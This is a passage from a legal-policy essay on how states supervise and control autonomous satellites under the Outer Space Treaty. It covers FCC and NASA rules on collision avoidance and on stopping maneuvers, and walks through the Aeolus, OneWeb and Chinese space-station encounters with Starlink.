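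### Twice-yearly reports on Starlink

SpaceX's reports to the FCC show how a state can supervise an operator through reporting. The FCC asks how many conjunctions the company identified, how many led to a maneuver or to coordination with another operator, and what difficulties arose. In its report of July 1, 2026, SpaceX gave the maneuver totals for the six months to May 31 and named the ten objects its satellites had most often moved to avoid. One Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 maneuvers. SpaceX also listed the satellites it had begun to remove from orbit and noted whether it was still in contact with each one that had not yet burned up.

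The FCC learned of these maneuvers between one and seven months after they happened, too late to correct any of them. It could still have noticed a trend, such as a sudden rise in maneuvers around one object, and asked SpaceX to explain it or change its practice.

In its report, SpaceX answers the FCC's question about conjunctions by giving the number of maneuvers but not the total number of conjunctions it identified. The FCC would need to request different data to calculate how often the software found a close approach and decided not to move the satellite.

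This supervision also began when SpaceX volunteered to report, and the FCC wrote the company's commitments into its orders of 2021 and 2022. SpaceX complains that few other operators have to report their avoidance maneuvers, and that some companies that want to sell services in the United States license their satellites abroad and deny that US rules bind them. SpaceX would benefit if its competitors had to file the same reports, but the complaint is fair, because the FCC can learn little about a fleet's decisions from a company that reports none of them.

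In July 2026, the FCC adopted a replacement for its satellite licensing rules. *Ground Control to Major Reform* (Perry and Goel, 2026) explains that the new rules require every licensee to share ephemeris data. The requirement also covers operators of foreign-licensed satellites that have permission to serve the US market. Most licences will run for 20 years, and the FCC will presume that applications that comply with its rules are in the public interest. Once the rules take effect, operators will have to disclose more about where their satellites are going, but the FCC will have fewer routine opportunities to ask how those satellites make decisions.

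### Four hard cases

Reports and software updates depend on the operator still having staff. If an operator went bankrupt and everyone left, a traditional satellite would stop maneuvering once nobody sent it commands, but an autonomous one might keep avoiding debris until its fuel ran out, using tracking data that nobody was updating and without sharing its plans.

The state would still be responsible if the company failed. Gabrynowicz testified to Congress that the US government's responsibility for private space activities "exists in perpetuity". The usual penalties would be useless, because revoking a defunct company's licence does not move a satellite. The UN General Assembly recommended that states ensure continuing supervision when a satellite changes hands in orbit, which helps if someone buys the fleet. If nobody does, the state needs another party that can command the satellites,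 and it has to arrange this before the company fails. A state that made no such arrangement could well be in breach of Article VI for failing to plan for the company's collapse, regardless of how fast the software made decisions.

Retraining a model means running its learning process again on new data, which can change its decisions without anyone rewriting a rule. Suppose a regulator tests a constellation's maneuver software before licensing it, and the operator later retrains the software. The operator and the satellites are the same, but the regulator has not tested the version now in use. Unless the authorization covers later versions, the state has arguably not authorized what the satellites are now doing.

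Requiring a new licence for every update would solve this, but it would also delay updates that correct faults. The US Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) offers a more flexible solution. Operators in a new certification program would have to give the office timely notice of material changes, including changes to safety-critical systems. The office would then decide whether to amend the certification or require a new one. Retrained collision-avoidance software would presumably count as a material change.

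The proposal does not clearly require operators to wait for approval before making a change. An operator could probably install an urgent repair and report it afterwards, which is sensible. But it could perhaps install a retrained system in the same way, even one the office would have rejected, and the satellites would then run unapproved software until the office reacted.

Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, considered whether a software developer's state is responsible under Article VI. The IISL working group imagined a case in which State A operates a communications satellite, a company in State B developed and maintains its AI, the cloud server is in State C, and the data center is in State D.

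The working group could not agree on which was the appropriate state. One member argued that State B could be responsible if developing the AI counts as a national activity in outer space, since probably only State B could supervise the software's maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and operates the satellite. The group's report also includes the argument that developing AI is not a space activity, because navigation software is a component like a camera or a solar panel.

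The comparison with solar panels is convincing for software that a developer delivers once, but less so if the developer keeps changing the software after launch, because no manufacturer can redesign a solar panel in orbit. Which state should supervise the changes then depends largely on who installs them. If the operator tests each update and decides whether to load it, State A can supervise by forbidding the operator to load updates it has not tested. If the developer sends updates straight to the satellite, it is helping to fly the satellite, and State B has good reason to supervise that work. Resolution 68/74 is compatible with this division. The Assembly listed the operation and control of objects in orbit among the activities that national laws may cover, and mentioned the design and manufacture of spacecraft only as a further possibility.

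**A probe hours away by radio.** Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, discusses Interstellar Probe, a concept for a spacecraft that would travel to 50 astronomical units, or 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Light and radio signals take about 499 seconds to cover one astronomical unit:

50 × 499 seconds ≈ 25,000 seconds ≈ 6.9 hours

A controller who queried the probe would wait nearly 14 hours for a reply. If a private company flew the mission, neither the company nor its state could correct anything as it happened. Yet Article VI expressly covers private activities on "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which include Mars, where a reply can take 40 minutes. It would be odd for the treaty to require supervision of private activity on Mars but define supervision in a way that made it impossible there.

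Haqq-Misra thinks it is unclear what continuing supervision means for missions like these. Governments may find continuous monitoring impractical, and few may have the expertise to judge a company's new technology. Remote supervision is possible to an extent, and Haqq-Misra expects the first such missions to establish how states do it. Breakthrough Starshot, a concept for sending hundreds or thousands of tiny probes toward Alpha Centauri, would be an extreme case, since a signal from there takes more than four years to arrive. Human intervention beyond the initial programming would be close to impossible. A state could do little after launch except listen, so nearly all its influence would come from the conditions it set beforehand. If Martin and Freeland's statement were read as a strict legal rule, no company would be allowed to fly such a mission.

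### The American gap over novel activities

The United States divides supervision of private space activity among several agencies. The FAA licenses launches and reentries and reviews payloads, the FCC licenses radio communications, and the Office of Space Commerce licenses remote sensing, mainly observation of the Earth from orbit. Communications and imaging satellites fit this system. A company that wants to repair satellites, manufacture goods in orbit or run a space station may need some of the same licenses, but no agency clearly has the power to authorize and supervise the activity itself. Automation will matter a great deal in some of these activities, such as satellite repair, where a craft has to approach and touch another satellite.

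In August 2025, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorizing such "novel" activities. The Office of Space Commerce published its plan for a Space Commerce Certification in March 2026. An American company would describe its mission, name the US nationals responsible for it and promise to meet the certification's requirements. The office would normally have 120 days to decide, or 180 if agencies disagreed. It could refuse only if the company seemed unlikely to keep its commitments, or if the mission endangered national security, foreign relations, international obligations or safety in ways that conditions could not fix.

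Supervision after approval would be light and could consist of limited reporting and periodic attestations that the company is keeping its commitments. The office would look more closely after a material change, credible signs of non-compliance, or a new security, foreign policy or safety concern. The UN General Assembly suggested similar reporting in 2013, but it also suggested inspections. The plan requires named people to take responsibility for the mission but does not require them to monitor the spacecraft. Its list of what an application should contain, which is not exhaustive, does not mention how the mission divides decisions between people and software.

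The plan's main weakness under Article VI is that certification is voluntary. If a company prefers the existing licences, the Commerce Department "may work with" other agencies to keep track of its novel activities. But the treaty requires states to authorize and supervise all private activities, including those of companies that don't apply for certification. Montgomery's argument about self-execution helps explain why the program is voluntary. The department relies on its general powers to promote space commerce, which it considers sufficient for an opt-in program. It acknowledges that much novel activity falls outside existing legislative authority, so it could not easily make certification compulsory without a new law.

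Other agencies could help enforce the certification. The FCC could waive its own debris rules for a certified company on the condition that it comply with its certification, and take enforcement action if it did not. This would affect only companies that had applied for certification.

The law firm Adams and Reese also objects, in Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch*, that the plan appears to circumvent the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the plan may increase the uncertainty it aims to reduce.

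The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* gave companies until October 5, 2026, to volunteer for a pilot phase. According to its *Space Commerce Certification* page, the office selected four participants in November and is evaluating their missions. It has also published a first version of the application form for comment. For now, a company outside the pilot still faces the same patchwork of licences to fly an automated repair craft, and the United States would still have trouble naming the agency that supervises the repair.

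## Control and the power to stop a spacecraft

Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty covers the spacecraft itself, whereas Article VI covers a state's oversight of its companies. Under Article VIII, the state that carries an object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space or on a celestial body. Jurisdiction is a state's power to apply its law. The treaty does not define control, which could mean either the legal authority to direct the spacecraft or the practical ability to do so.

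Control may mean legal authority, in which case the registering state has the right to decide what happens to the object even when nobody can carry out the decision. It may instead mean practical ability, in which case someone must be able to send the spacecraft an instruction that it will follow. Under the second reading, a state could break the treaty by registering a satellite that no person can stop.

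### Legal authority or a working link

The treaty's wording gives some support to reading "control" as a practical ability to command a spacecraft. Lawyers try to give each word of a treaty an effect, and "control" seems to add nothing if it only repeats "jurisdiction". Safety is another reason for this reading, because other states share the orbits and a right to give orders does little for their safety if the satellite cannot receive any.

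But control, in the legal sense, can add to jurisdiction even if it doesn't mean having a radio link to the satellite. A state with jurisdiction can fine or prosecute the people who fly a satellite, and one that also has control can direct what happens to the satellite and refuse to let anyone else touch it.

The surrounding text fits legal authority better. The same phrase covers the personnel of a space object. If an astronaut refused an order from the ground, the state could do little until the astronaut came home, but it would be strange to say the state had broken the treaty. Article VIII also provides that launching an object does not change who owns it and that states that find an object must return it to the registering state, and both provisions settle who is entitled to the object. The Registration Convention also lets several launching states agree among themselves about jurisdiction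 and control, and legal authority is easier to assign by agreement than a radio link is.

Suppose a satellite's battery fails and the satellite permanently stops responding to commands. If "control" in Article VIII means the practical ability to operate a satellite, every state with a dead satellite on its registry would be in breach, because the article contains no exception for accidents. If it means legal authority, the registering state still has control, and a company that wanted to remove the satellite from orbit would need that state's permission.

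American licensing rules also treat the loss of a satellite as something to plan for, not as a breach in itself. Under the new rules in the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an operator that plans to let a low-orbit satellite burn up in the atmosphere must complete the disposal within five years of the mission's end, "barring catastrophic failure of satellite components". For this purpose, the mission ends when the satellite can no longer maneuver to avoid collisions. The five years therefore begin if its thrusters fail, even if its radio still works and customers are still using it.

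A satellite that does not respond to commands is a harder case because it may keep acting. Its receiver may have broken, an intruder may have changed its access codes, or its software may reject commands that it classifies as unsafe. The state still has legal control in a limited sense, since it can fine the operator or revoke its licence, but neither measure stops the satellite.

The cause matters more under a state's other duties, such as supervision. The FCC requires licensees to secure satellite commands against unauthorized access, so an operator that left them unprotected would have broken a rule, but a receiver could fail without anyone being at fault. Software that rejects commands is a design choice. An onboard check that blocks a mistyped thruster command could save the satellite, but the check becomes dangerous if nobody can override it.

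A small satellite might carry a transmitter but no receiver, so it could broadcast measurements until its battery died but never take commands. This example gives the strongest support for reading "control" as the practical ability to command a satellite, because a state can hardly "retain" something that it allowed the company to leave out.

Yet the FCC's rules do not exclude such a satellite. They define the end of mission separately for spacecraft that cannot avoid collisions, and they allow a satellite to end its transmissions by running down its battery. Although one country's rules cannot settle what a treaty means, how states apply a treaty is evidence of its meaning, and the United States licenses Starlink, by far the largest constellation.

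"Control" in Article VIII is therefore better read as legal authority. The weakness of this reading is that a state could hardly ever breach the article through a satellite's design. It could register satellites that accepted no commands and still have "control" of them. Any duty to keep a working command link would have to come from the treaty's other articles or from national licences.

### The argument that AI abdicates control

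In *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty* (2018), Long asks whether a state that relies on AI in its space objects gives up the control that Article VIII obliges it to retain. Long reads "shall retain" as a duty. On that reading, a state that lets onboard software make decisions that controllers used to make may be giving up control it has no right to give up. Long compares this with driverless cars, for which some American jurisdictions were considering laws to guarantee that a human could override the AI in certain circumstances.

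One reply is that someone who delegates a decision has not given it up as long as they can take it back. Starlink satellites choose their own avoidance maneuvers, but SpaceX can change their settings, and the FCC can order the company to do so. The software has no legal authority that competes with the state's. For decades, satellites have also carried out stored commands while out of contact, and it would be odd if the state lost control each time one passed below the horizon.

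The comparison with cars also partly undermines the argument. A legislature that passes an override law for cars adds a requirement that existing law lacked. Lawmakers can likewise require an override in a satellite's licence, which would be unnecessary if Article VIII already required one.

A satellite cannot pull over and stop as a car can. In low orbit, it travels at about 7.5 kilometers per second whatever its controllers do, and canceling a maneuver only leaves it on its old path, which may lead to a collision. Launch crews can destroy a rocket that goes astray, but breaking up a satellite would add debris to the orbit. Overriding a satellite is useful only if the person doing it knows which of the available paths is safe.

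Long's concern is strongest when people can command a spacecraft only through an AI model. For example, a satellite might receive goals in ordinary language, such as "stay clear of the station", and use a model to turn them into thruster firings. The command to stop would also pass through the model, so a model that misinterpreted a goal might misinterpret that command too. Engineers could avoid this with a separate circuit that disconnects the model without sending a command through it. Article VIII probably does not require such a circuit, but a regulator that wanted a working link would have to check the route that a stop command takes through the spacecraft, which would reveal much more than the sophistication of the software.

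### Switching off the transmitter

The FCC licenses radio communications, so its clearest rules about stopping a satellite concern the transmitter, not the thrusters. On July 22, 2026, it voted to replace Part 25, its old satellite rules, with a new Part 100. The order carried over most of the operating rules with little or no change, although the FCC (2026) announced that it had rebuilt the rules "from first principles".

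One of the operating rules requires satellites and ground stations to be able to stop transmitting. The satellite needs a device that ensures "definite cessation of emissions", and the rule lists battery life, timers and ground command as examples. Part 25 had a section with the same heading, "Cessation of emissions", according to Lexaris' *47 CFR Part 25*.

Only ground command lets a person choose when a satellite stops transmitting. A satellite with a five-year timer will definitely stop, but it could drown out another satellite's signals in its first week. The FCC separately requires operators to take all measures necessary to resolve harmful interference, but does not prescribe how. Its 2025 proposal would also have required applicants to certify "the capability immediately to cease transmissions", according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Seeks Comments on Complete Overhaul of Satellite Space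 and Earth Station*. A battery that runs down over months would not provide that capability. The operator would need a command link, or software that detected the interference and switched off the transmitter.

The rules are stricter for a small class of low-orbit satellites that relay short data messages and share frequencies with government weather satellites. These satellites must turn themselves off if 72 hours pass without a reset signal from the licensee's ground station. They must also be able to shut down instantly on command.

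The 72-hour timer resembles the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. It would silence a satellite whose receiver had broken, because the satellite could no longer receive the reset signal. It would also silence a bankrupt company's abandoned satellites three days after the ground station closed. However, a computer can send the reset signal, so a working ground station could keep resetting the timer with nobody there. The timer also shuts off only the radio. A satellite that kept maneuvering after that would be more dangerous to nearby spacecraft, because it could no longer transmit where it was going.

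Licensees that share a band with the Defense Department's weather satellites must also be able to move all their satellites to a new frequency within 125 minutes of being told that the department requires it. They must try to reduce this to 90 minutes as they build ground stations outside the Americas, presumably because the order reaches each satellite only when it passes over a station.

The licensee must demonstrate once a year, on the department's instruction, that it can make the change. If it fails, the FCC must impose whatever further conditions are needed to protect the military satellites, which can include an immediate end to the interfering transmissions. The demonstrations are valuable because an unused power can be lost without anyone noticing, for example when experienced staff leave or a software update changes how commands work.

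Part 100 also defines sufficient control for equipment on the ground. A company can hold a single licence for many user terminals, such as the dishes on Starlink customers' roofs. Because the FCC considers it impossible for the company to keep physical control of every device, it requires the licensee to control the network and be able to stop any device's transmissions, and regards this as sufficient control. A similar standard would suit autonomous satellites. They could maneuver without a person directing each maneuver, as long as someone could stop them.

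### Someone on duty

Part 25 required a "trained operator" to be present at a ground station, or at a designated remote control point, whenever the station was transmitting. The operator had to be a person but did not need a licence. The text was in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw, and CustomsMobile's *Control of transmitting stations* still listed it in February 2026.

A licensee could run a station remotely only if the person at the control point could monitor its transmissions and adjust them enough to keep the station within its licence. That person had to suspend the station immediately if the licensee detected a deviation, or if the FCC or another licensee reported a problem. Transmissions about immediate danger to life or property could continue.

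This resembles a human on the loop, but the person was watching the ground station rather than the satellite. Whenever a controller or a computer sent a command to a satellite, a trained person had to be on duty somewhere, but that person did not have to approve or read the command. The rule did not require anyone to be on duty when a satellite planned and flew a maneuver while out of contact, because no ground station was transmitting to it. The rule also set no limit on how many stations one person could watch.

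Part 100 adds a requirement that licensees give the FCC the names and telephone numbers of the people responsible for collision avoidance before a satellite begins operating. These people must be available around the clock and be "authorized and capable of making operational decisions". NASA, SpaceX, Blue Origin and several other companies had asked for this requirement.

A licensee therefore cannot meet the requirement with a call center that only takes messages. But the person on duty may have nothing to do until somebody calls, and the rule does not expressly require the satellite to carry out that person's decision. If the software has no way to cancel a maneuver, the person could decide to cancel one but be unable to. A regulator could read "capable" to include the means of carrying out a decision, in which case the licensee would have to give the person on duty a way to stop the satellite.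 The FCC did not state in its order whether it intended this reading.

The person also has to be easy to reach, because an out-of-date telephone number could leave another operator with no one to talk to when a close approach is four hours away. The FCC had proposed that licensees report changes to their contact details within 48 hours, but it kept the existing ten-day limit after companies objected that two days could fall on a weekend or a holiday. It also declined SpaceX's request to make applicants certify that they would post the details on Space-Track, the website the US military uses to share tracking data. Instead, it encourages operators to share the details and expects its Space Bureau to consider a requirement later.

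The FCC requires an operator that receives a conjunction warning to "take all possible steps to assess and mitigate the collision risk". The steps it lists include contacting the operator of the other spacecraft, sharing ephemerides, and changing the satellite's attitude (the direction it faces) or its operations. The FCC used to have applicants promise this in their applications, but now it imposes the obligation directly. The obligation falls on the company, which can meet much of it with software, and the wording does not require a person to read the warning.

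Part 100 also requires operators of non-geostationary satellites to file twice-yearly reports like SpaceX's. The reports must state how many conjunctions the operator identified, which would let the FCC work out how often the software or a person took no action. NASA also wanted information about high-risk events and the quality of operators' ephemerides. The FCC declined for now, citing the burden on companies, and asked for further comment.

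According to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), most of the order takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, but some sections must wait for review by the White House budget office. Perry and Goel add that existing licensees must comply from the effective date, subject to the terms of their authorizations.

The FCC is also considering whether every satellite it licenses should have a control point in the United States. At present, an operator may command its satellites from abroad if it gives the FCC the locations of its ground stations or the details of a control center. A domestic control point would connect the two meanings of control, because the state could enforce an order at the place where the command can be sent, though it would not guarantee that anyone there was monitoring the satellite.

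### NASA's advice on automated maneuvers

NASA's August 2026 handbook covers thrusters, which the FCC's rules on transmissions do not cover. It includes nine recommendations for constellations whose software plans and carries out maneuvers. These recommendations were not new in that edition, since its list of changes does not mention automation.

NASA recommends that people be able to pause or abort any maneuver for safety reasons, whether software on the ground or on the satellite planned it. It says they might need to if screening shows that the maneuver would cause a new conjunction, or if people at two companies are managing a conjunction together and want the satellite to stay on its present path.

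Controllers can abort a maneuver only if they know about it. NASA also recommends that the satellite tell ground control about each maneuver early enough for U.S. Space Command to screen it and someone to respond. Without enough notice, an abort command could come too late. Suppose a satellite passes over its only ground station every 95 minutes, and just after one pass its software plans a maneuver for an hour later. The satellite will have fired its thrusters about 35 minutes before anyone can send a command. Relay satellites or more ground stations would give controllers time to respond, as would a rule in the software against maneuvering before the next contact.

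Aborting a maneuver can also be dangerous. NASA advises operators to carry out a maneuver as announced unless safety requires a change, because other operators plan around it. Suppose two companies agree that one satellite will move and the other will hold its course. With 20 minutes left, a controller sees an odd thruster reading and aborts the maneuver. Now neither satellite will move. NASA recommends quickly submitting a new ephemeris when a maneuver does not happen as planned, but that may come too late for the other company to act. A controller who can abort a maneuver therefore needs to see what other operators have been promised, as well as the state of the satellite.

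Another recommendation is that an automated system be able to suspend its conjunction assessment so that another operator can maneuver. Controllers on a traditional mission may spend hours on a plan that assumes the automated satellite will follow its published path. If the satellite recalculates every ten minutes and reacts to their plan, it could move into the space they have chosen. Suspending the assessment keeps the satellite predictable, which protects decisions made by people at the other organization.

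The satellite may be less able to respond to other objects during a suspension, so a long one would exchange one risk for another. NASA does not set a maximum length. A suspension covering only the conjunction under discussion would be safer if the software allowed it. NASA also expects that person-to-person contact will not keep up with very large constellations, and that operators will need a more automated way to exchange plans.

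NASA's handbook advises operators to announce maneuvers at least 16 hours in advance, whether software or people planned them, because NASA calculates that the military's conjunction screening process can take that long. U.S. Space Command runs its screening every eight hours, and an ephemeris that just misses one run has to wait for the next.

As Hejduk and colleagues described them in 2023, Starlink's satellites typically maneuvered much sooner than this after choosing a plan, and relied on the very large screening volume that SpaceX requested. NASA also recommends a large volume, but only in addition to screening the maneuver itself. A large volume works well for debris, which cannot change course, but less well for other satellites that may be planning their own maneuvers.

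Faster screening would remove most of the need for 16 hours' notice. NASA is working with industry on a prototype that would screen new ephemerides almost immediately and help determine which of two spacecraft is responsible for moving. SpaceX already returns screening results in under a minute. Faster screening should make flying safer, but it could also reduce the time controllers have to review maneuvers. The 16-hour notice gives them that time, although NASA chose the figure for a different reason. If regulators want controllers to keep it, they will have to require it separately.

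NASA also recommends that operators explain their automation to U.S. Space Command before launch, including how much ground controllers know in advance about autonomous maneuvers, what the satellite reports before and after each one, and whether people on the ground can override it. A regulator could learn much of what it needs to know about human oversight of the satellite from these disclosures. Under its rule on control arrangements, the FCC collects only the ground stations' details or a contact at the control center. The Commerce Department could request the same information NASA recommends in its proposed certification for novel missions.

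### Which rules bind

NASA's handbook describes operators as "obligated" to allow 16 hours for screening, but NASA cannot impose that obligation on a private company. NASA's own missions must follow separate procedural requirements, and the handbook offers their managers guidance on meeting them.

NASA's advice can still reach private operators through the FCC, which asks NASA to review licence applications and considers its comments on new rules. For example, NASA advises operators to keep a round-the-clock contact and asked the FCC to require one, which Part 100 now does. The FCC has not done the same for the ability to abort a maneuver. Its section on space safety requires satellites to be trackable and operators to respond to conjunction warnings, but does not mention stopping a maneuver.

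The table sorts the rules by what they require of people. "Binding" means binding on the licensees that the rule covers.

| What it demands | Rule or recommendation | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A human decision | None | — |
| A human power to stop | Instant shutdown of certain data-relay satellites on command | Binding, Part 100 |
| | Ability to end a user terminal's transmissions | Binding, Part 100 |
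| | Ability to pause or abort any automated maneuver | NASA advice |
| | Ability to suspend automatic conjunction assessment | NASA advice |
| A person present or reachable | Trained person on duty while a ground station transmits | Binding, Part 25 |
| | Collision-avoidance contact available at all hours | Binding, Part 100 |
| A result or record | Transmissions that end by battery, timer or command | Binding, Part 100 |
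| | Automatic shutoff of certain data-relay satellites after 72 hours without a reset signal | Binding, Part 100 |
| | Response to conjunction warnings | Binding, Part 100 |
| | Shared ephemerides and twice-yearly safety reports | Binding, Part 100 |
| | At least 16 hours' notice of maneuvers | NASA advice |
| | Description of the satellite's autonomy before launch | NASA advice |

NASA recommends that two operators agree on which satellite should move. This agreement comes closest to a human decision, but it does not belong in the first row because NASA expects software to take over much of the exchange.

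The binding rules that require a power to stop a spacecraft's activity cover only its radio transmissions. An American company could follow every binding rule in the table and still fly satellites whose maneuvers nobody could cancel, as long as it responded to warnings, kept a decision-maker by the telephone, shared its ephemerides and filed its reports. The FCC could close this gap by making NASA's recommendation on aborting maneuvers a licence condition. It would also need to require that controllers hear about each maneuver in time to abort it, and that they give periodic demonstrations, as it already does for companies that share frequencies with military weather satellites.

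## Consultation and due regard between automated satellites

In a conjunction, being able to stop one satellite does not let an operator control the other. When the two belong to different countries, Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty sets out what those countries owe each other. Critics argue that the article assumes people have time to talk, and that they have none when satellites maneuver by themselves.

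### What Article IX requires

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to conduct all their activities in space "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". If a state "has reason to believe" that an activity planned by it or its nationals "would cause potentially harmful interference" with the peaceful space activities of others, it must hold "appropriate international consultations" before the activity goes ahead. A state that expects to suffer the interference may also request consultation.

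The treaty does not define due regard. UNIDIR's *Due Regard*, a lexicon entry from the UN's disarmament research institute, finds no uniform consensus on its meaning and draws on the law of the sea, where states must refrain from acts that might adversely affect others' use of the sea. Applied strictly in a crowded orbit, that standard would forbid almost any launch, because every new satellite is another object for others to avoid. A workable reading must depend on how large the burden is and what the operator did to reduce it.

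The duty to consult is firmer, but it also has limits. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on satellites that would beam solar power to Earth, concluded that a state must consult other states when its activities threaten to harm them, but that those states cannot veto the activities. After hearing their objections, the state may still go ahead, as long as it gives due regard to their interests.

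### The argument from speed

Ormsbee (2025), who teaches space law at the US Air Force Academy, writes in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* that Article IX assumed operators would have time to communicate. Ormsbee argues that automated systems now change a satellite's orbit in "split-second decisions", which leaves no time to consult, and that the maneuvers may themselves be harmful interference. One of the paper's proposed remedies is "instantaneous consultations between non-human actors".

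This overstates the speed. Software may choose a maneuver in a split second, but the satellite usually carries it out much later. In 2023, a Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically maneuvered within about five hours of settling its plan. One control room can easily telephone another in that time, but a foreign ministry is unlikely to get an answer from its counterpart, and Article IX puts the duty on states. (Ormsbee describes it as binding companies too, but the text mentions only states.) Controllers who plan a maneuver by hand two days ahead also leave little time for formal talks between governments, so automation did not create this difficulty.

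The argument also holds only if an avoidance maneuver is the kind of activity that calls for consultation, and it usually isn't. The maneuver is meant to make a collision less likely, and a state will rarely have reason to believe that a maneuver that passed screening would interfere with anyone. If every maneuver counted, the United States might have to consult about Starlink more than a thousand times a day. The phrase "activity or experiment planned" better fits larger undertakings that operators plan weeks or years ahead, such as deploying a constellation or lowering a satellite through the altitude of a crewed space station.

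A single maneuver could still qualify if the operator knew it would bring the satellite close to someone else's. Ormsbee's better objection is that the treaty's concept of interference does not account for many automated systems reacting to one another. One thruster firing may be harmless, but a fleet that constantly revises its plans makes a whole band of orbits hard for others to predict. That is a reason for states to consult about the fleet and how its software behaves, which they can do before launch, when there is time for diplomacy.

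### The 2019 guidelines

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities on June 20, 2019 (*Implementing the Long-Term Sustainability Guidelines*). NASA (2021) describes the 21 guidelines as voluntary. They are more specific than Article IX about what operators and states should do day to day.

Guideline B.4 in UNOOSA's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* recommends conjunction assessment "during all orbital phases of controlled flight". These phases include the climb to a working orbit and the descent from it, when a satellite crosses other operators' altitudes, and software can do the assessment in all of them.

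Another guideline asks states to share "regularly updated contact information" for the bodies that may exchange data on spacecraft operations and conjunctions. These include those that process incoming incident reports, according to the passage quoted in Space in Africa's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Space Activities* (2021). The request makes most sense if the contact is a person with the authority to respond, though a computer could receive the reports. The guidelines also recommend sharing orbit and maneuver information.

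A state does not break the treaty merely by ignoring a voluntary guideline. The guidelines can still affect how lawyers interpret due regard, because a state that agreed in 2019 that operators should share contact details would find it awkward to argue later that sharing them was unreasonable.

### What operators did in practice

The first well-known case began in late August 2019, when US tracking data showed that Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), might pass dangerously close to SpaceX's Starlink 44 satellite on Monday, September 2. ESA (2019) gave a day-by-day account. Its staff contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, and SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to act. The probability of collision (Pc) first passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening. ESA prepared a maneuver to raise Aeolus by 350 meters, and its staff sent the commands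 on Sunday, when Pc was about 1 in 1,000. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted approach.

People made the decisions on both sides, but a software bug disrupted their communication. In a statement printed by ROOM (2019), SpaceX said it had last emailed the Aeolus team on Wednesday, when the probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000. It said a bug in its on-call paging system then kept the person on duty from seeing ESA's messages about the rising risk. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said that nobody was at fault and called negotiation by email archaic.

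The early exchange was still useful. SpaceX had said it would not move Starlink 44, so ESA could plan its own maneuver knowing where the satellite would be.

OneWeb, another internet constellation, got the same assurance in 2021 by having SpaceX switch its software off. According to OneWeb, the US military projected on March 30 that OneWeb-0178, a newly launched satellite, would pass about 60 meters from Starlink-1546 on April 3, with a 1.3% chance of a collision. SpaceX's director of satellite policy gave the FCC an hour-by-hour account of what followed (Goldman, 2021).

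OneWeb emailed on the evening of April 1, and SpaceX replied within minutes. The companies held two calls on April 2. On the first, OneWeb acknowledged that it had understated the uncertainty in its predictions, which can make a close pass look more dangerous than it is. SpaceX offered to maneuver manually, but both sides agreed to wait for better tracking data. On the second call, less than two hours later, SpaceX wanted to keep waiting. OneWeb's satellites needed more time to plan a maneuver, so OneWeb decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to turn off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546. SpaceX did so. OneWeb-0178 maneuvered about 16 hours later, and the satellites passed roughly 1,100 meters apart.

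This is SpaceX's version. A OneWeb official told the *Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX had switched the system off because it could do nothing to avoid a collision. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX told the FCC OneWeb had offered to retract its statements, and that OneWeb replied it had made no such offer and stood by its story. Both companies agree that SpaceX turned the system off, and OneWeb praised the exchange of data between their engineers.

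Ormsbee opens with this incident as an example of automation advancing faster than the law, but it is a poor example, because people had 41 hours between the first email and the maneuver and used them to negotiate. The problem was that OneWeb could not plan around a satellite that might change course by itself. A critic quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* said that an automated system is not enough if the other operator cannot understand what it is trying to do. Suspending the system solved the problem for one conjunction, and NASA now recommends that automated satellites allow this.

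### China's space station

The operators did not communicate before either of the two encounters that China reported in 2021. The Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations informed the Secretary-General in its *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021* (2021) that China's crewed space station had moved to avoid Starlink satellites on July 1 and October 21. The mission wrote that the satellite in the second encounter was maneuvering continuously and that "the manoeuvre strategy was unknown".

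The astronomer Jonathan McDowell checked both encounters against public orbital data, and The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reproduces his findings. On July 1, Chinese controllers moved the station about three and a half hours before a pass that would have come within about a kilometer. The Starlink satellite, which was descending toward disposal, appears to have made a small avoidance maneuver around the same time. If so, both spacecraft maneuvered without either side knowing the other's plan. On October 21, the station moved nearly 19 hours before a predicted pass within one kilometer. The Starlink satellite, which was climbing, does not appear to have made an avoidance maneuver.

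The United States replied on January 28, 2022, that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency notification and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact. China's foreign ministry said that officials had emailed several times and received no answer. It also objected that the United States could not set the threshold for an emergency alone (Zhao, 2022, *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*). According to SpaceNews, a SpaceX vice president had said in November 2021 that the company did not know exactly whom to contact in China and passed its information to the State Department without knowing what happened next. The 2019 guideline on contact details was supposed to prevent this kind of confusion.

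China based its complaint on Article V, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts, and on Article VI. It did not invoke Article IX, which lets a state request consultation about another's planned activity. Listner, in *China, Article V, Starlink, and hybrid warfare*, calls the use of Article V curious and notes that the American reply did not challenge it. The July encounter would have suited Article IX fairly well, because the Starlink satellite spent more than five weeks descending to about 382 kilometers, close to the station's altitude, which gave the two governments ample time to talk. China sent its note five months after the first encounter and the American reply took another eight weeks, delays that no change to the satellites' software would have shortened.

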